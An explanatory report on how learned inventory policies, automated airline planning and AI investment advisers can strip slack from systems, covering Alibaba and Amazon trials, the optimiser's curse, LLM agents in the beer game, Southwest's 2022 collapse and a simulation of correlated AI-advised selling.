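Many learned policies are trained in a simulation, where the designers decide what can go wrong. According to Xie and colleagues, Alibaba's earlier reinforcement-learning work dealt mainly with suppliers delivering less than the company had ordered during the COVID-19 shortages. In the simulation that trains the newer policy, every order arrives in full after a fixed delay. Xie and colleagues report that a simpler simulation allows better training, which in their experience of ordinary trading outweighs the benefit of more realistic detail.

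A standard research problem has the same gap. In it, a buyer can order from a cheap supplier that takes four periods to deliver or an expensive one that delivers at once. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) notes that supply in this problem never stops, and creates a second version with disruptions and several hidden levels of risk. A policy trained only on the original version could learn to use the fast supplier when demand surges, but it couldn't learn that having a second supplier also protects against a closure.

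Historical data also depend on past decisions. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives the example of a company that keeps all ten units of a product in New York. The company can't tell from its records how well it would have served customers if it had kept five units in New York and five in Los Angeles. If a company has always run lean, its data will contain little about what a larger buffer would have done.

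The lack of unusual data can also make a policy behave erratically under stress. Maggiar, Andaz and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, mapped the orders a learned policy would place at different stock levels. A sensible policy orders less when it has more stock, but this one sometimes didn't. In normal operation it reached only a small cluster of stock levels, and it made more of these errors outside that cluster, where it had learned little. Alibaba's formula, which subtracts existing stock from a target, discourages the worst of these errors but adds no information about disruptions.

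How much this matters after a real change in conditions is less clear. *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated assigning COVID-19 patients to hospitals, using 1,274 days of US data, and changed the conditions halfway through. A learner built to detect such changes did significantly better afterwards than a similar one that wasn't. But *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) found that, without retraining, a learned policy for a children's heart-scanning unit did about as well in changed conditions as a good fixed rule. That test was fairly gentle, since the appointment schedule was the same every day and only the patients' arrival times varied.

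Weather forecasting offers a harder test, because anyone can later check the forecast against what the storm did. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storms from 2020 to 2024 and found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better overall than physics-based models but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested newer AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational versions of two models beat a conventional forecast by a wider margin near cyclones than they did worldwide. AI models can therefore get better at predicting extreme events when they have enough examples. Cyclones provide new examples every year, but a warehouse may have no record of its main supplier ever closing.

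### Why the chosen plan is riskier than it looks

More accurate records don't fully solve the problem, because an optimiser compares many plans and picks the one that looks best. Suppose ten supply routes each have a true daily shock risk of 1% and 500 days of records. A typical route has about five recorded shocks. Any single route has a 12% chance of having two or fewer, which would put its estimated risk below the 0.5% at which reserves become worth holding. But there is a 73% chance that the best-looking of the ten has two or fewer. The optimiser would then choose that route and keep no reserve for it, even though its true risk is the same as the others'.

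Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each of the ten estimates is correct on average, and the error comes from selecting the most favourable one. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best plan. The truly best plan's estimate is correct on average, and that plan is worth at least as much as the chosen one. On average, the chosen plan's estimate is therefore at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever errors affect the choice.

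With three equally good plans and independent errors, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. With ten plans, the average overestimate is 1.54 times the standard deviation. A faster computer that compares more plans can therefore make the winning estimate less reliable, though each extra plan adds less to the overestimate than the one before. The effect is smaller if one plan is clearly better than the rest, or if all the estimates share the same error.

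*The optimizer's curse* (2026), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. In the example, choosing the best-looking route does no harm, because all ten are equally risky. Using the same over-optimistic estimate to decide how much reserve to keep does the harm.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the winner's curse can persist even with unlimited data. To apply the argument to a hospital ward, suppose useful output rises in proportion to occupancy up to 95%, then falls steeply to zero at 100%. An analyst fits a straight line through zero to perfect data from every level of occupancy. Up to 95% occupancy, the line is wrong by at most about 7% of maximum output. Its highest prediction is 97.5% of maximum output, at 100%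 occupancy, so the optimiser fills the ward and useful output falls to zero.

No real ward collapses this abruptly, and Bastani and colleagues concede that their example is stylised. They argue that models with many variables have far more places for such errors. The optimiser tends to select plans for which the model is too optimistic, and these can easily be the ones with little data. Checking the plan with a second model, trained on separate data, doesn't help if that model has the same bias.

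The problem is common in operations research. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 in the journal *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy and then reported how much it would improve results. All but two relied on a model's predictions to calculate the improvement, and 35 used the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. The researchers also simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no method could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation still showed an employment gain of about 60%. Managers who cut slack because they expected such a gain would lose the slack without getting the gain.

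### Why good tuning creates new weak points

An optimiser with the right objective and an accurate record of past disturbances can still make the system more fragile to disturbances of another kind. Carlson and Doyle show this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and each spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. An algorithm plants trees one at a time wherever they most increase the expected number left after a fire. It ends up with a dense forest, divided by firebreaks, in which trees still cover more than 90% of the grid after an average spark.

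The algorithm concentrates firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken blocks where they are rare. A smaller example shows the drawback. Suppose two separate woods of 60 trees each share four firebreaks, and 90% of sparks hit the left wood. The best plan puts three firebreaks on the left, making four blocks of 15 trees, and one on the right, making two blocks of 30.

| Plan | Average trees burnt, 90% of sparks on the left | Average trees burnt, 90% of sparks on the right |
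|---|---|---|
| Three firebreaks left, one right | 16.5 | 28.5 |
| Two firebreaks in each | 20 | 20 |

The tuned plan is better as long as the sparks follow the old pattern, and much worse if the pattern reverses. Carlson and Doyle also found that tuned plans are extremely sensitive to design flaws. A single tree in the wrong place lets fire through a firebreak, while one more tree in a randomly planted forest makes almost no difference. Tuning is still worthwhile in their model, since random planting at the same density leads to much larger fires on average, and the tuned plan is weak only against events that its design didn't allow for.

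A hospital that matches nurse shifts to last year's arrivals, or a retailer that places stock according to past sales, may create similar weak points. This is an inference, because Carlson and Doyle say their model doesn't realistically represent any specific system. They also note that designers can give up some yield for protection against other disturbances. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer added an aversion to large losses to the same kind of model, which made disastrous fires far less likely. A tuned system's fragility therefore depends partly on how heavily rare disasters count in its objective.

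### What AI adds to lean management

Managers cut slack long before they had AI. Just-in-time production, which Toyota pioneered, replaces large stocks with small, frequent deliveries. The Minneapolis Fed's *Death to inventories long live inventories* describes how inventories fell from the 1990s into the mid-2000s as American firms adopted it and similar methods. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a comparable drift towards the limits of safe operation in organisations run entirely by people.

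Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, studied about 2,500 American manufacturers from 1971 to 2019, of which roughly 185 had adopted just-in-time. After adoption, a firm's inventory fell by about 13% relative to sales, and its sales rose by about 9% and became steadier. But when unfilled orders built up across the economy, a sign of supply trouble, these firms' sales were 30% to 50% more sensitive to the backlog than other firms' sales. Among customers of the same supplier in the same year, just-in-time firms also lost about 9% more sales when bad weather hit that supplier, although a broader comparison showed no clear difference.

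Ortiz cautions that the benefits may partly reflect which firms chose to adopt just-in-time production. The estimated loss of output across the economy also depends on the model. In the 2023 version of *Spread Too Thin*, output falls more than twice as far in a supply disruption as it would in an economy resembling the 1970s and 1980s. In an earlier version, Ortiz (2022) compared the economy with one that had no just-in-time firms and found a contraction only about 15% deeper. Both versions support the objection that people can make supply chains efficient and fragile without AI.

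People can also change course after a bad experience. Dunn and Leibovici (2023), in *Supply Chain Disruptions and Inventory Dynamics*, found that firms appeared to be moving away from just-in-time and holding more of the materials they need for production. A policy that learns only from the latest 90 days would have no data from the pandemic that prompted this change, so its managers would have to apply that lesson themselves by changing its objective. Alibaba's system allows this by turning managers' targets for service and turnover into weights in the score.

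AI might add to the older problem through speed, finer control, uniformity and the removal of informal reserves. There is some direct evidence on speed. The US ratio of inventory to sales took about half a century to fall by 20%, while Alibaba's rollout in April 2025 cut its stock by an estimated 7%. The comparison is rough, since one company can change faster than a whole economy and Alibaba's previous software was already automated. Software can also rebuild a buffer quickly if someone tells it to, as long as suppliers can still deliver.

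The evidence for finer control is stronger. Alibaba's policy sets a separate target for each product at each warehouse. It cut turnover time by about four days for the fastest-selling domestic goods and by less than one day for the slowest. A manager applying a simple rule to a whole category would probably have left excess stock of many products at many warehouses. Since stockouts didn't noticeably rise, that excess seems to have been of little use in ordinary conditions. Nobody has reported whether it would have helped in a disruption.

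Alibaba also shows that AI can make decisions more uniform. It used to train separate models for groups of similar products, but now uses one policy for everything. The risk this creates is still only inferred. Suppose ten warehouses each face a 1% daily chance of a shock, and each estimates that chance from 500 days of its own records. Each has a 12% chance of wrongly keeping no reserve, so on average about one of the ten does. If all ten share one such estimate, there is a 12% chance that none has a reserve.

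Sharing data can also reduce the error. If shocks hit the warehouses independently, one model that learns from all ten sets of records would make this mistake less than one time in a thousand. But if every shock hits all ten at once, the extra records don't help, and the chance of a shared mistake stays at 12%. Uniform software therefore protects well against local shocks but poorly against those that hit every site.

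The claim about informal reserves has the least evidence. Staff often keep a little extra that no plan mentions, such as the 50 cartons left over from a cancelled order. Once those cartons are in the stock record, a formula like Alibaba's subtracts them from the next order, and the reserve is gone within one ordering cycle. That follows from the formula, but Xie and colleagues don't report how much informal stock Alibaba's warehouses had or whether the software removed any. Staff who want to keep such a reserve have a reason to leave it out of the record, but then nobody else can find it in an emergency.

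## What has automated planning done to supply chains and airlines?

Software that cuts a warehouse's surplus stock can also cut its protection against shortages, depending on how it decides which stock is surplus. Amazon and Alibaba have cut stock with learned ordering policies and seen no clear loss of sales or availability. Airlines face a similar problem with spare aircraft and crews, and Southwest Airlines' operational collapse in December 2022 is one of the best-documented failures of a heavily automated operation.

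### From forecast to order

Alibaba's policy replaced predict-then-optimise, a two-step method that forecasts a range of possible demand and then picks a stock level from that range. Suppose a lost sale costs a retailer $4 in profit and an unsold unit costs $1. One more unit is worth stocking as long as the chance of selling it is above 20%. The retailer therefore stocks enough to meet all demand 80% of the time. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor model, after a seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers to buy.

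The model suits a newspaper better than a warehouse, because warehouse orders overlap, delivery times are unpredictable, and competitors change their prices. Most customers who find an empty shelf go elsewhere, and surveys suggest that only 15–23% are willing to wait. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon, like Alibaba, replaced the two steps with a single reinforcement-learning policy.

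They trained the policy by replaying history. They assumed that Amazon's own orders don't affect demand, prices, costs or delivery times, so the computer could rerun the same weeks with different orders and calculate the profit from each. When a product had been out of stock, they estimated the missing demand from the number of people who viewed its web page and the usual share of viewers who buy. Because every step of the replay is simple arithmetic, the computer could also work out how a small change to each setting in the neural network would alter total profit, and adjust the settings to increase it.

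The data covered 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019, with the last 19 weeks held back for testing. In one set of tests, the learned policy earned 79% of the profit of an imaginary buyer who knew the future. The newsvendor rule earned 65%, and a version the researchers adjusted by hand earned 74%. The hand-adjusted rule therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the learned policy's improvement over the original rule.

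Amazon then ran a randomised trial on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. It held about 12% less stock of products under the learned policy than of those under the existing system, give or take six percentage points, and revenue did not differ significantly. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of efficiency than most company results.

The trial is much weaker evidence about resilience. In the simulator, suppliers always deliver everything Amazon orders. Madeka and colleagues warn in a footnote that this could make their comparisons misleading, because a policy that always buys more might do better in reality, "simply by virtue of holding more buffer inventory" when deliveries fall short. They recommend continually checking the simulator against reality. The live trial involved real suppliers, so frequent short deliveries could have shown up as lost revenue. The effect of a rare event,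 such as a major supplier closing, probably would not have shown up unless one happened during those 26 weeks.

### The newer deployments

Amazon's later work came a little closer to addressing backup supply. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* applied a version of the same training method to buying from two suppliers and to goods that spoil. It also built known features of good ordering rules into the network.

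Alibaba piloted its policy on 10% of its imported products in July 2024, before the large rollout of April 2025. It compared the change in their results with the change for the other 90%. Xie and colleagues report that turnover time fell by 9.5 days more in the pilot group, and that the stockout rate also fell by 0.83%. But Alibaba had chosen these products because their stock was badly managed. Some of them might have improved anyway, and the gains in the 2025 rollout were much smaller.

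Alibaba also compared July and August 2025 with the same months of 2024 and found that turnover time for imports had dropped by 20%. It chose those months because they have no major promotions that could distort the comparison. That is sensible for measuring efficiency, but it means the test covered a calm period.

*ORPR* (2025) describes a trial at JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, in September 2025. The researchers compared the new model with the company's existing software on holding cost, turnover and the in-stock rate. Because the sales records couldn't show what would have happened under different orders, they left out the stockout rate and the losses from stockouts, which a buffer exists to prevent. By October the model managed 331 products and had reduced costs.

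### When buying patterns changed in 2020

The first months of the COVID-19 pandemic would have been a much harder test, because demand for some goods jumped within days while demand for others collapsed. Suppose, for example, that software predicts daily sales from the average of the last 90 days, and demand doubles from 100 units a day to 200. After 30 days at the new level, the forecast has risen only to 133. If demand drops back to 100 after 45 days, the forecast is 150 and the software orders too much. Some of the surge remains in the average for another 90 days.

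Stockouts make the first error worse. If the warehouse can ship only 100 units a day, the sales record still shows 100, and the forecast doesn't rise at all. Page views like those Amazon uses would reveal some of the unrecorded demand, though panic could also change the share of viewers who want to buy.

Published work on the large learned systems gives little evidence of how they would have coped with the pandemic. Amazon's data end about seven months before it disrupted American shopping. Alibaba's published work from the pandemic concerned short deliveries rather than forecasts that missed a change in demand. Neither *Deep Inventory Management* nor *DeepStock* reports forecast errors from the spring of 2020, so they can't show whether a learned policy would have recovered faster than the older two-step method.

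### Language models in the beer game

Simulations let researchers repeat the same change in demand many times. The best known is the beer game, which business schools have used since the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next company up the chain. They pay to store beer and pay a penalty for orders they can't yet fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks.

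Small changes in customer demand usually turn into large swings in the factory's orders, which is called the bullwhip effect. Researchers measure it by dividing the variance of a company's orders by the variance of its customer's orders. A ratio above 1 means the company is amplifying the swings.

Forecasting methods and large, infrequent orders are among the causes, but people also fail to count all the goods already on the way. Suppose a wholesaler is ten cases short of its target and orders ten extra. A week later nothing has arrived, so it orders another ten. Both orders then arrive and leave it with ten cases too many. Its supplier, meanwhile, has seen two weeks of unusually high orders and may overreact in turn. Alibaba's formula avoids the wholesaler's mistake by subtracting goods on the way. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) summarises earlier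 experiments in which language-model agents, like people, failed to count all the stock on the way.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared language models playing all four roles in a supply chain with more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Older models without reasoning abilities had about twice the students' costs. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, without any special preparation, had costs 33% lower than the students', and Alibaba's small Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower. With spending limits and better information, the best setup had costs 80% lower.

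Those figures are averages, and results varied widely between identical games. The spread in the table is the standard deviation as a share of average cost over 30 runs of a 25-week game.

| Model and setup | Average cost | Spread | Cost of the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
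| Qwen-3 4B with extra training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

On average, GPT-5 mini's costs were a third lower than the student teams', but in its worst run they were higher than the average team's. A company that adopted it because of its average results could still have a very bad half-year.

The differences between runs also grew along the chain. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in a given week were nearly the same in every run, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. These orders varied more in later weeks because early differences changed stock levels, which changed the next orders. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect refers to swings from week to week within one game. When they held customer demand at four cases every week, orders still varied, so the models were creating the instability themselves.

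Asking the model the same question 100 times and using the most common answer didn't help. Long and colleagues conclude that the problem is more a poor ordering method than random noise. The method gives too much weight to unfilled orders and too little to beer already on the way. Two other remedies worked much better. One was a limit on each agent's total spending, set at twice total customer demand, which stopped the largest panic orders and cut the average cost by 22% and the worst by 45%. But a limit that is too tight could stop a company from responding to a real emergency, and nobody knows total demand in advance.

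The other remedy was extra training on thousands of simulated decisions. This worked well when all four agents learned from one another's experience, but when each learned only from its own costs, the chain did worse than with no extra training. This matters because in real supply chains the retailer and the factory usually belong to different companies that don't share their costs.

More information did not always help. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs for all the models tested, but the stronger models did worse when they were also given five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility. Data on stock levels and shipments under way often made the order swings worse, although a person would find these figures useful.

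The experiments show that language-model agents can run a simple supply chain at a low average cost, but that the chain can still be fragile. They don't show how the agents would handle a factory closure, because the main test included only one change, a rise in demand from four cases a week to eight. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may order more steadily. Comparing them will take many runs, because *MANGO Arena* (2026), which tests language-model agents in a simulated supply chain with disruptions, found enough variation between runs to reverse conclusions about which model was better.

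### The Southwest failure of December 2022

A missing crew in one city can force an airline to cancel a flight in another. On 21 December 2022, a winter storm hit Denver, the largest station of the US carrier Southwest Airlines. Southwest's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), said in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, a written statement to the US Senate, that the airline had planned to cancel some flights in advance, but the weather was worse than forecast. Southwest cancelled nearly all its Denver flights from the evening of 21 December until the morning of 23 December, and nearly all its flights at Chicago Midway, its second-largest station, from midday on 22 December until the end of 23 December.

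A quarter of Southwest's crews begin and end their work at those two airports. Crews usually work three-day assignments across the network, so when a crew couldn't start in Denver, its later flights from other cities had no crew either. As the storm moved east, more airports had trouble, and communication between the control centre, the airports and the crew schedulers got worse. Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well before departure, but now it was cancelling them one after another at short notice, and every cancellation meant more changes to crew schedules.

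By 24 December, the schedulers were falling behind in recording each crew's assignment. The software that reassigns crews was still running, but it needed those records to be up to date. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, said that pilots spent hours on hold trying to reach the schedulers and that some had no hotel room. Staff tracked crews by hand, and on the night of 26 December Watterson told employees that the airline's technology couldn't match available crews with available aircraft. During the disruption, Southwest flew 517 aircraft without passengers to get them and their crews to the right places.

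On 26 December Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. It used that time to move crews and aircraft into position. Flying less also led to fewer new changes to crew schedules, which gave schedulers a chance to clear their backlog. The airline returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems.

Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The department made sure passengers received more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. The $140 million penalty was for poor customer service, missing flight notifications and slow refunds, not for how Southwest built its schedule. Southwest estimated that the failure cost it more than $1.1 billion (Fortune, 2023).

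### How much of the failure came from optimisation?

Southwest used a program called the Baker to find new routes for aircraft and passengers after a disruption. According to Murray, it didn't properly account for crews, and on 23 December it produced a recovery plan that didn't match where crews were available. A separate program planned for pilots and flight attendants, and its solutions could contradict the Baker's plan. When an optimiser's objective omits something essential like crew locations, it can produce a plan that is excellent for aircraft but fails because the pilots are in another city.

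Old processes and missing software functions seem to explain more of the collapse. Murray said that other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble, and blamed Southwest's outdated scheduling practices and the patchwork of systems around the program. Watterson accepted that the software needed a new function to repair a large backlog of broken crew assignments. Neither described a machine-learning system, so the failure is evidence about automated planning in general and only indirectly about AI.

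It is harder to say whether Southwest had removed too much slack. In June 2021, after the airline had added 18 cities in 16 months, the union warned that there was no margin for error. Four months later, thunderstorms in Florida led to a similar failure, and Southwest cancelled more than 2,200 flights. In November 2022 the chief executive said that the airline had outgrown its tools. But Watterson told the Senate that Southwest had more employees per aircraft than ever, and Murray agreed that there were enough pilots. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers instead of flying the planes.

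Southwest therefore had reserve pilots but couldn't find and use them in time. It had much less slack elsewhere. It didn't have enough covers to protect aircraft engines from the cold, and Murray said it had no extra schedulers on standby. The most important shortage may have been of staff time to update crew records, which an airline wouldn't count when measuring how fully it used its aircraft and pilots. The Department of Transportation had also been investigating whether Southwest's schedule was unrealistic, but it closed that inquiry without a finding.

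Although Watterson was defending the management and Murray was criticising it, the two witnesses agree on the main sequence of events and on the failure to match crews with aircraft.

Southwest later spent $112.4 million on its control centre, partly on optimisers that help aircraft and crews recover from disruptions. In return, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) cancelled the last $11 million of the fine. Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, Southwest rose from sixth to third among the ten largest US airlines for punctuality, and from eighth to third for the share of flights completed. The department attributed the improvement largely to this investment, but other spending may also have contributed, since Southwest had put more than $1 billion into its operations overall. Watterson's statement also ranks Southwest third for punctuality in January 2023,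 only weeks after the failure. Annual rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, so they can't show how the new optimisers would handle another storm of that size.

### Putting airline buffers where the risk is

An airline can protect passengers from smaller disruptions by leaving more time between connecting flights, but this makes the trip longer. In *Resolve the Conflict Between Efficiency and Resilience* (MIT Sloan Management Review, May 2026), Yasin Alan, Vishal Ahuja and Mazhar Arıkan argue that airlines don't have to choose between efficiency and resilience. Their advice, as summarised in the same magazine's *Airlines Opt for Efficiencies That Make the System Fragile* (2026), is to measure what matters to customers, place buffers where analysis shows they do most good, and count the likely cost of a disruption before selling a risky itinerary.

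The first recommendation addresses a gap in ordinary airline statistics, which track flights rather than passengers. Suppose a passenger's first flight is late and the second leaves on time without them. The airline records one punctual flight out of two, but the passenger may arrive many hours late. If an optimiser is scored on punctual flights, protecting that connection does not improve its score, and never holding the second flight might.

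Buffer time between flights is more useful where passengers who miss a connection would wait longer for the next flight. Suppose 100 passengers have a short connection, 20% of them miss it, and the next flight leaves six hours later. On average, they lose 120 hours in total. Moving them all to a connection one hour longer, which only 2% miss, adds 100 hours of planned travel but cuts the expected delay to 12 hours, saving eight hours overall. If the next flight left after only two hours, the longer connection would save 36 hours of delay but still add 100 hours of planned travel. If an airline added an hour to every connection, most of the time added on routes with frequent flights would be wasted.

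The study behind the argument, *The Role of Route-Level Decisions in the Efficiency and Resilience*, by the same three researchers, compared passengers' trips before and after the repeal of the Wright Amendment. Until 2014, that law prevented Southwest from flying nonstop from Dallas Love Field to most major destinations. The researchers measured efficiency by scheduled travel time and resilience by long delays. According to the University of Kansas' *Airlines can improve travel efficiency and resilience by incorporating passenger-level data*, the data covered about 20 million passengers over three years. The researchers used Houston's Hobby airport, where the law had not changed, to account for other trends.

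The effects differed widely between destinations. A new nonstop flight helps the people who take it, but the airline may then run fewer flights to the airport where they used to connect, which leaves other passengers with fewer alternatives after a delay. The researchers also calculated that moving Southwest passengers with very short connections to other itineraries would make long delays much less common, with no significant loss of efficiency.

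This result supports a weaker claim than the title of the MIT Sloan article suggests. It comes from a calculation with past data, and Southwest did not test it with real passengers. The study also describes efficiency and resilience as a trade-off that managers can handle better. An airline with poorly placed buffers can improve both by moving them, but after that, further protection will probably require longer travel times or more money.

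Even so, the study measured both efficiency and resilience before and after a real change, which the Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com trials did not. But that change was the end of a legal restriction, not the adoption of AI. The retailers' trials introduced AI but measured only cost, stock and ordinary service. Southwest's rankings cover the years before and after its new optimisers, but they can't separate the software's effect from that of the airline's other spending. None of this research compares how well an organisation withstood disruptions before and after it adopted AI.

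## What happens in financial markets when many firms automate the same decisions?

Financial markets have a longer record of automation under stress, because investors have used formulas to automate trades since the 1980s. When many investors need to sell at once, they can sell only to people who aren't selling, whereas a warehouse that runs short can often buy from someone else. Correlated behaviour, in which many decision-makers act alike at the same time because they share models, data or rules, can therefore use up a market's slack even when every firm manages its own risk sensibly.

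### What slack means in a market

A market can absorb a wave of selling if someone has the money to buy and is willing to. Suppose two funds each have $100 from investors and follow a rule that limits their shareholdings to four times their capital. The stretched fund borrows $300 to hold $400 of shares, while the cautious fund borrows $200 to hold $300. If shares rise by 1%, the stretched fund makes $4 before interest and the cautious fund makes $3, so the stretched fund looks more efficient in ordinary months.

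Then shares fall by 2%. The stretched fund now has $392 of shares and still owes $300. Its capital has dropped to $92 and its limit to $368, so it has to sell $24 of shares. The cautious fund has $94 of capital and a limit of $376, but holds only $294 of shares. It could buy up to $82 more, enough to buy what three stretched funds would have to sell.

The unused room under the cautious fund's limit is slack, and so is spare cash, but neither helps unless the manager chooses to buy while prices are falling. Much everyday buying comes from market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell and try to hold shares only briefly. They can withdraw within seconds if prices become erratic, so heavy trading on a normal day doesn't guarantee that a bad day will have liquidity, the ability to sell quickly without moving the price much.

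### How selling feeds on itself

The stretched fund's sale pushes the price down a little further, which reduces its capital again and forces another sale. Suppose many funds follow the same rule, and their sales after the first 2% fall push the price down by another 1%. That triggers half as much selling again, for a further 0.5%, and so on. The price ends up 4% lower. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives the general formula:

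total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

Here k is the further fall that each 1% fall causes through forced sales. It grows with the amount of money that follows the rule and with how sharply the rule reacts, and it shrinks when more buyers are ready. If k is 0.4, a 2% shock becomes a fall of 3.3%. If twice as much money follows the rule and k rises to 0.8, the same shock becomes a fall of 10%. Waiting time grew in the same way as the clinic approached full utilisation. A clinic manager can see how busy the doctor is, but a fund manager sees only one fund's sales and can't tell what k is for the whole market.

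The formula assumes that twice as much selling moves the price twice as far. In real markets, the effect is closer to a square root, so four times as much selling moves the price about twice as far. Most selling loops therefore weaken as they grow. Higher volatility strengthens them, because buyers pull back and each sale then moves the price more.

### 1987, 2007 and 2010

Portfolio insurance was a formula for limiting losses by selling some shares, or contracts linked to a share index, each time the market fell, and buying them back as it rose. In October 1987 investors managed $60–90 billion of shares this way, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling, as Kohli recounts. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. The formula relied on each investor being able to sell near the current price, which was reasonable for one fund but not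 for all of them selling at once. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash portfolio insurance caused, partly because share prices also collapsed in countries where few investors used it.

In August 2007, quantitative equity funds, which choose shares with statistical models, lost money because they had bought many of the same shares and bet against many of the same others. Khandani and Lo later reconstructed the episode and thought that one or more large funds probably had to sell in a hurry. Those sales caused losses at similar funds, which then cut their own positions and caused further losses. Most of these funds had balanced their bets to limit losses from a fall in the whole market, but this did little to protect them when the particular shares they all owned fell. Prices rebounded sharply within days, but funds that had already sold didn't benefit.

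On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes in what became known as the flash crash. US regulators found that a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 share-index contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly anyone was willing to keep the contracts. Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. The Dow was briefly down about 9% on the day before it recovered most of the sudden drop.

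### Kohli's model of AI investment advice

Kohli, an independent researcher, used a simulation to ask whether AI investment advice could recreate the conditions of the 1987 crash. In the scenario, millions of people talk to AI advisers that study the market, choose a portfolio, check its risk and place the trades. Most of these advisers run on a few companies' models. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and three providers received 88% of what businesses spent on access to such models in 2025.

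The simulated market has 20 large US shares. Their underlying price changes come from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days so that bad days still cluster. AI-advised clients own 5% of the market in the main runs. Each adviser favours some shares over others and updates a client's portfolio when the client gets in touch. Clients get in touch more often after a big market move.

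The software also checks every client's risk daily. Half the clients have a volatility target, which cuts their shareholdings when their portfolio's recent price swings exceed a limit. Thirty percent have a drawdown rule, which halves their shareholdings once their portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. The software trades immediately, and its sales lower prices according to the square-root rule. This effect fades over the following weeks.

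Kohli compares this with an older robo-adviser, a program that manages portfolios by fixed rules. It uses the same views and risk rules, but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days. The main measure, tail liquidation, counts only the price changes caused by the advisers' own trades. It is the size of the five-day fall in the whole market that is exceeded in just 1% of five-day periods.

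### Why millions of clients can act like two

The model also gives a way to calculate how independent the advisers really are. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in their views comes from each client's circumstances and 60% from the AI model. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers, an estimate based on experiments with real language models. The rest differs between providers, but at current shares there is a 66% chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same one. The average correlation between two clients' views is therefore:

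0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

Averaging n independent opinions divides their variance by n. Averaging millions of opinions with a correlation of 0.49 leaves 49% of the variance, about the same as averaging two independent ones (1 / 0.49 ≈ 2.0). Adding more clients doesn't reduce the variance further. Even a very large number of equal providers would be equivalent to only 3.5 independent opinions, because of what all the models have in common.

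The 40% for personal circumstances is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. At 80%, the same formula gives about six independent investors, which is still very few for a market with millions of clients.

### What happened in the simulated market

Tail liquidation rose from 0.62% when AI-advised clients owned 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Depending on the clients' share of the market, it was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with the older robo-adviser. This ratio compares the falls that the advisers' trades cause, not clients' total losses. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, so the true figure could be barely above 1.

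The market looked almost normal the rest of the time. Its annual volatility was 19.5% without AI advisers and 19.7% when their clients owned 15% of the market. A regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the change, much as a retailer can tell little from its stockout rate in a calm month about how it would cope if a supplier closed.

Kohli also replayed real crises with AI-advised clients owning 10% of the market. In 2020 the 20 shares fell by 39.7%, and the advisers would have deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In the much slower decline of 2008, they would have made the maximum fall about 1.5 percentage points smaller, because they sold early and started buying again before the market bottomed. In the model, the danger is mostly in fast crashes, when the risk rules lead many clients to sell within a few days.

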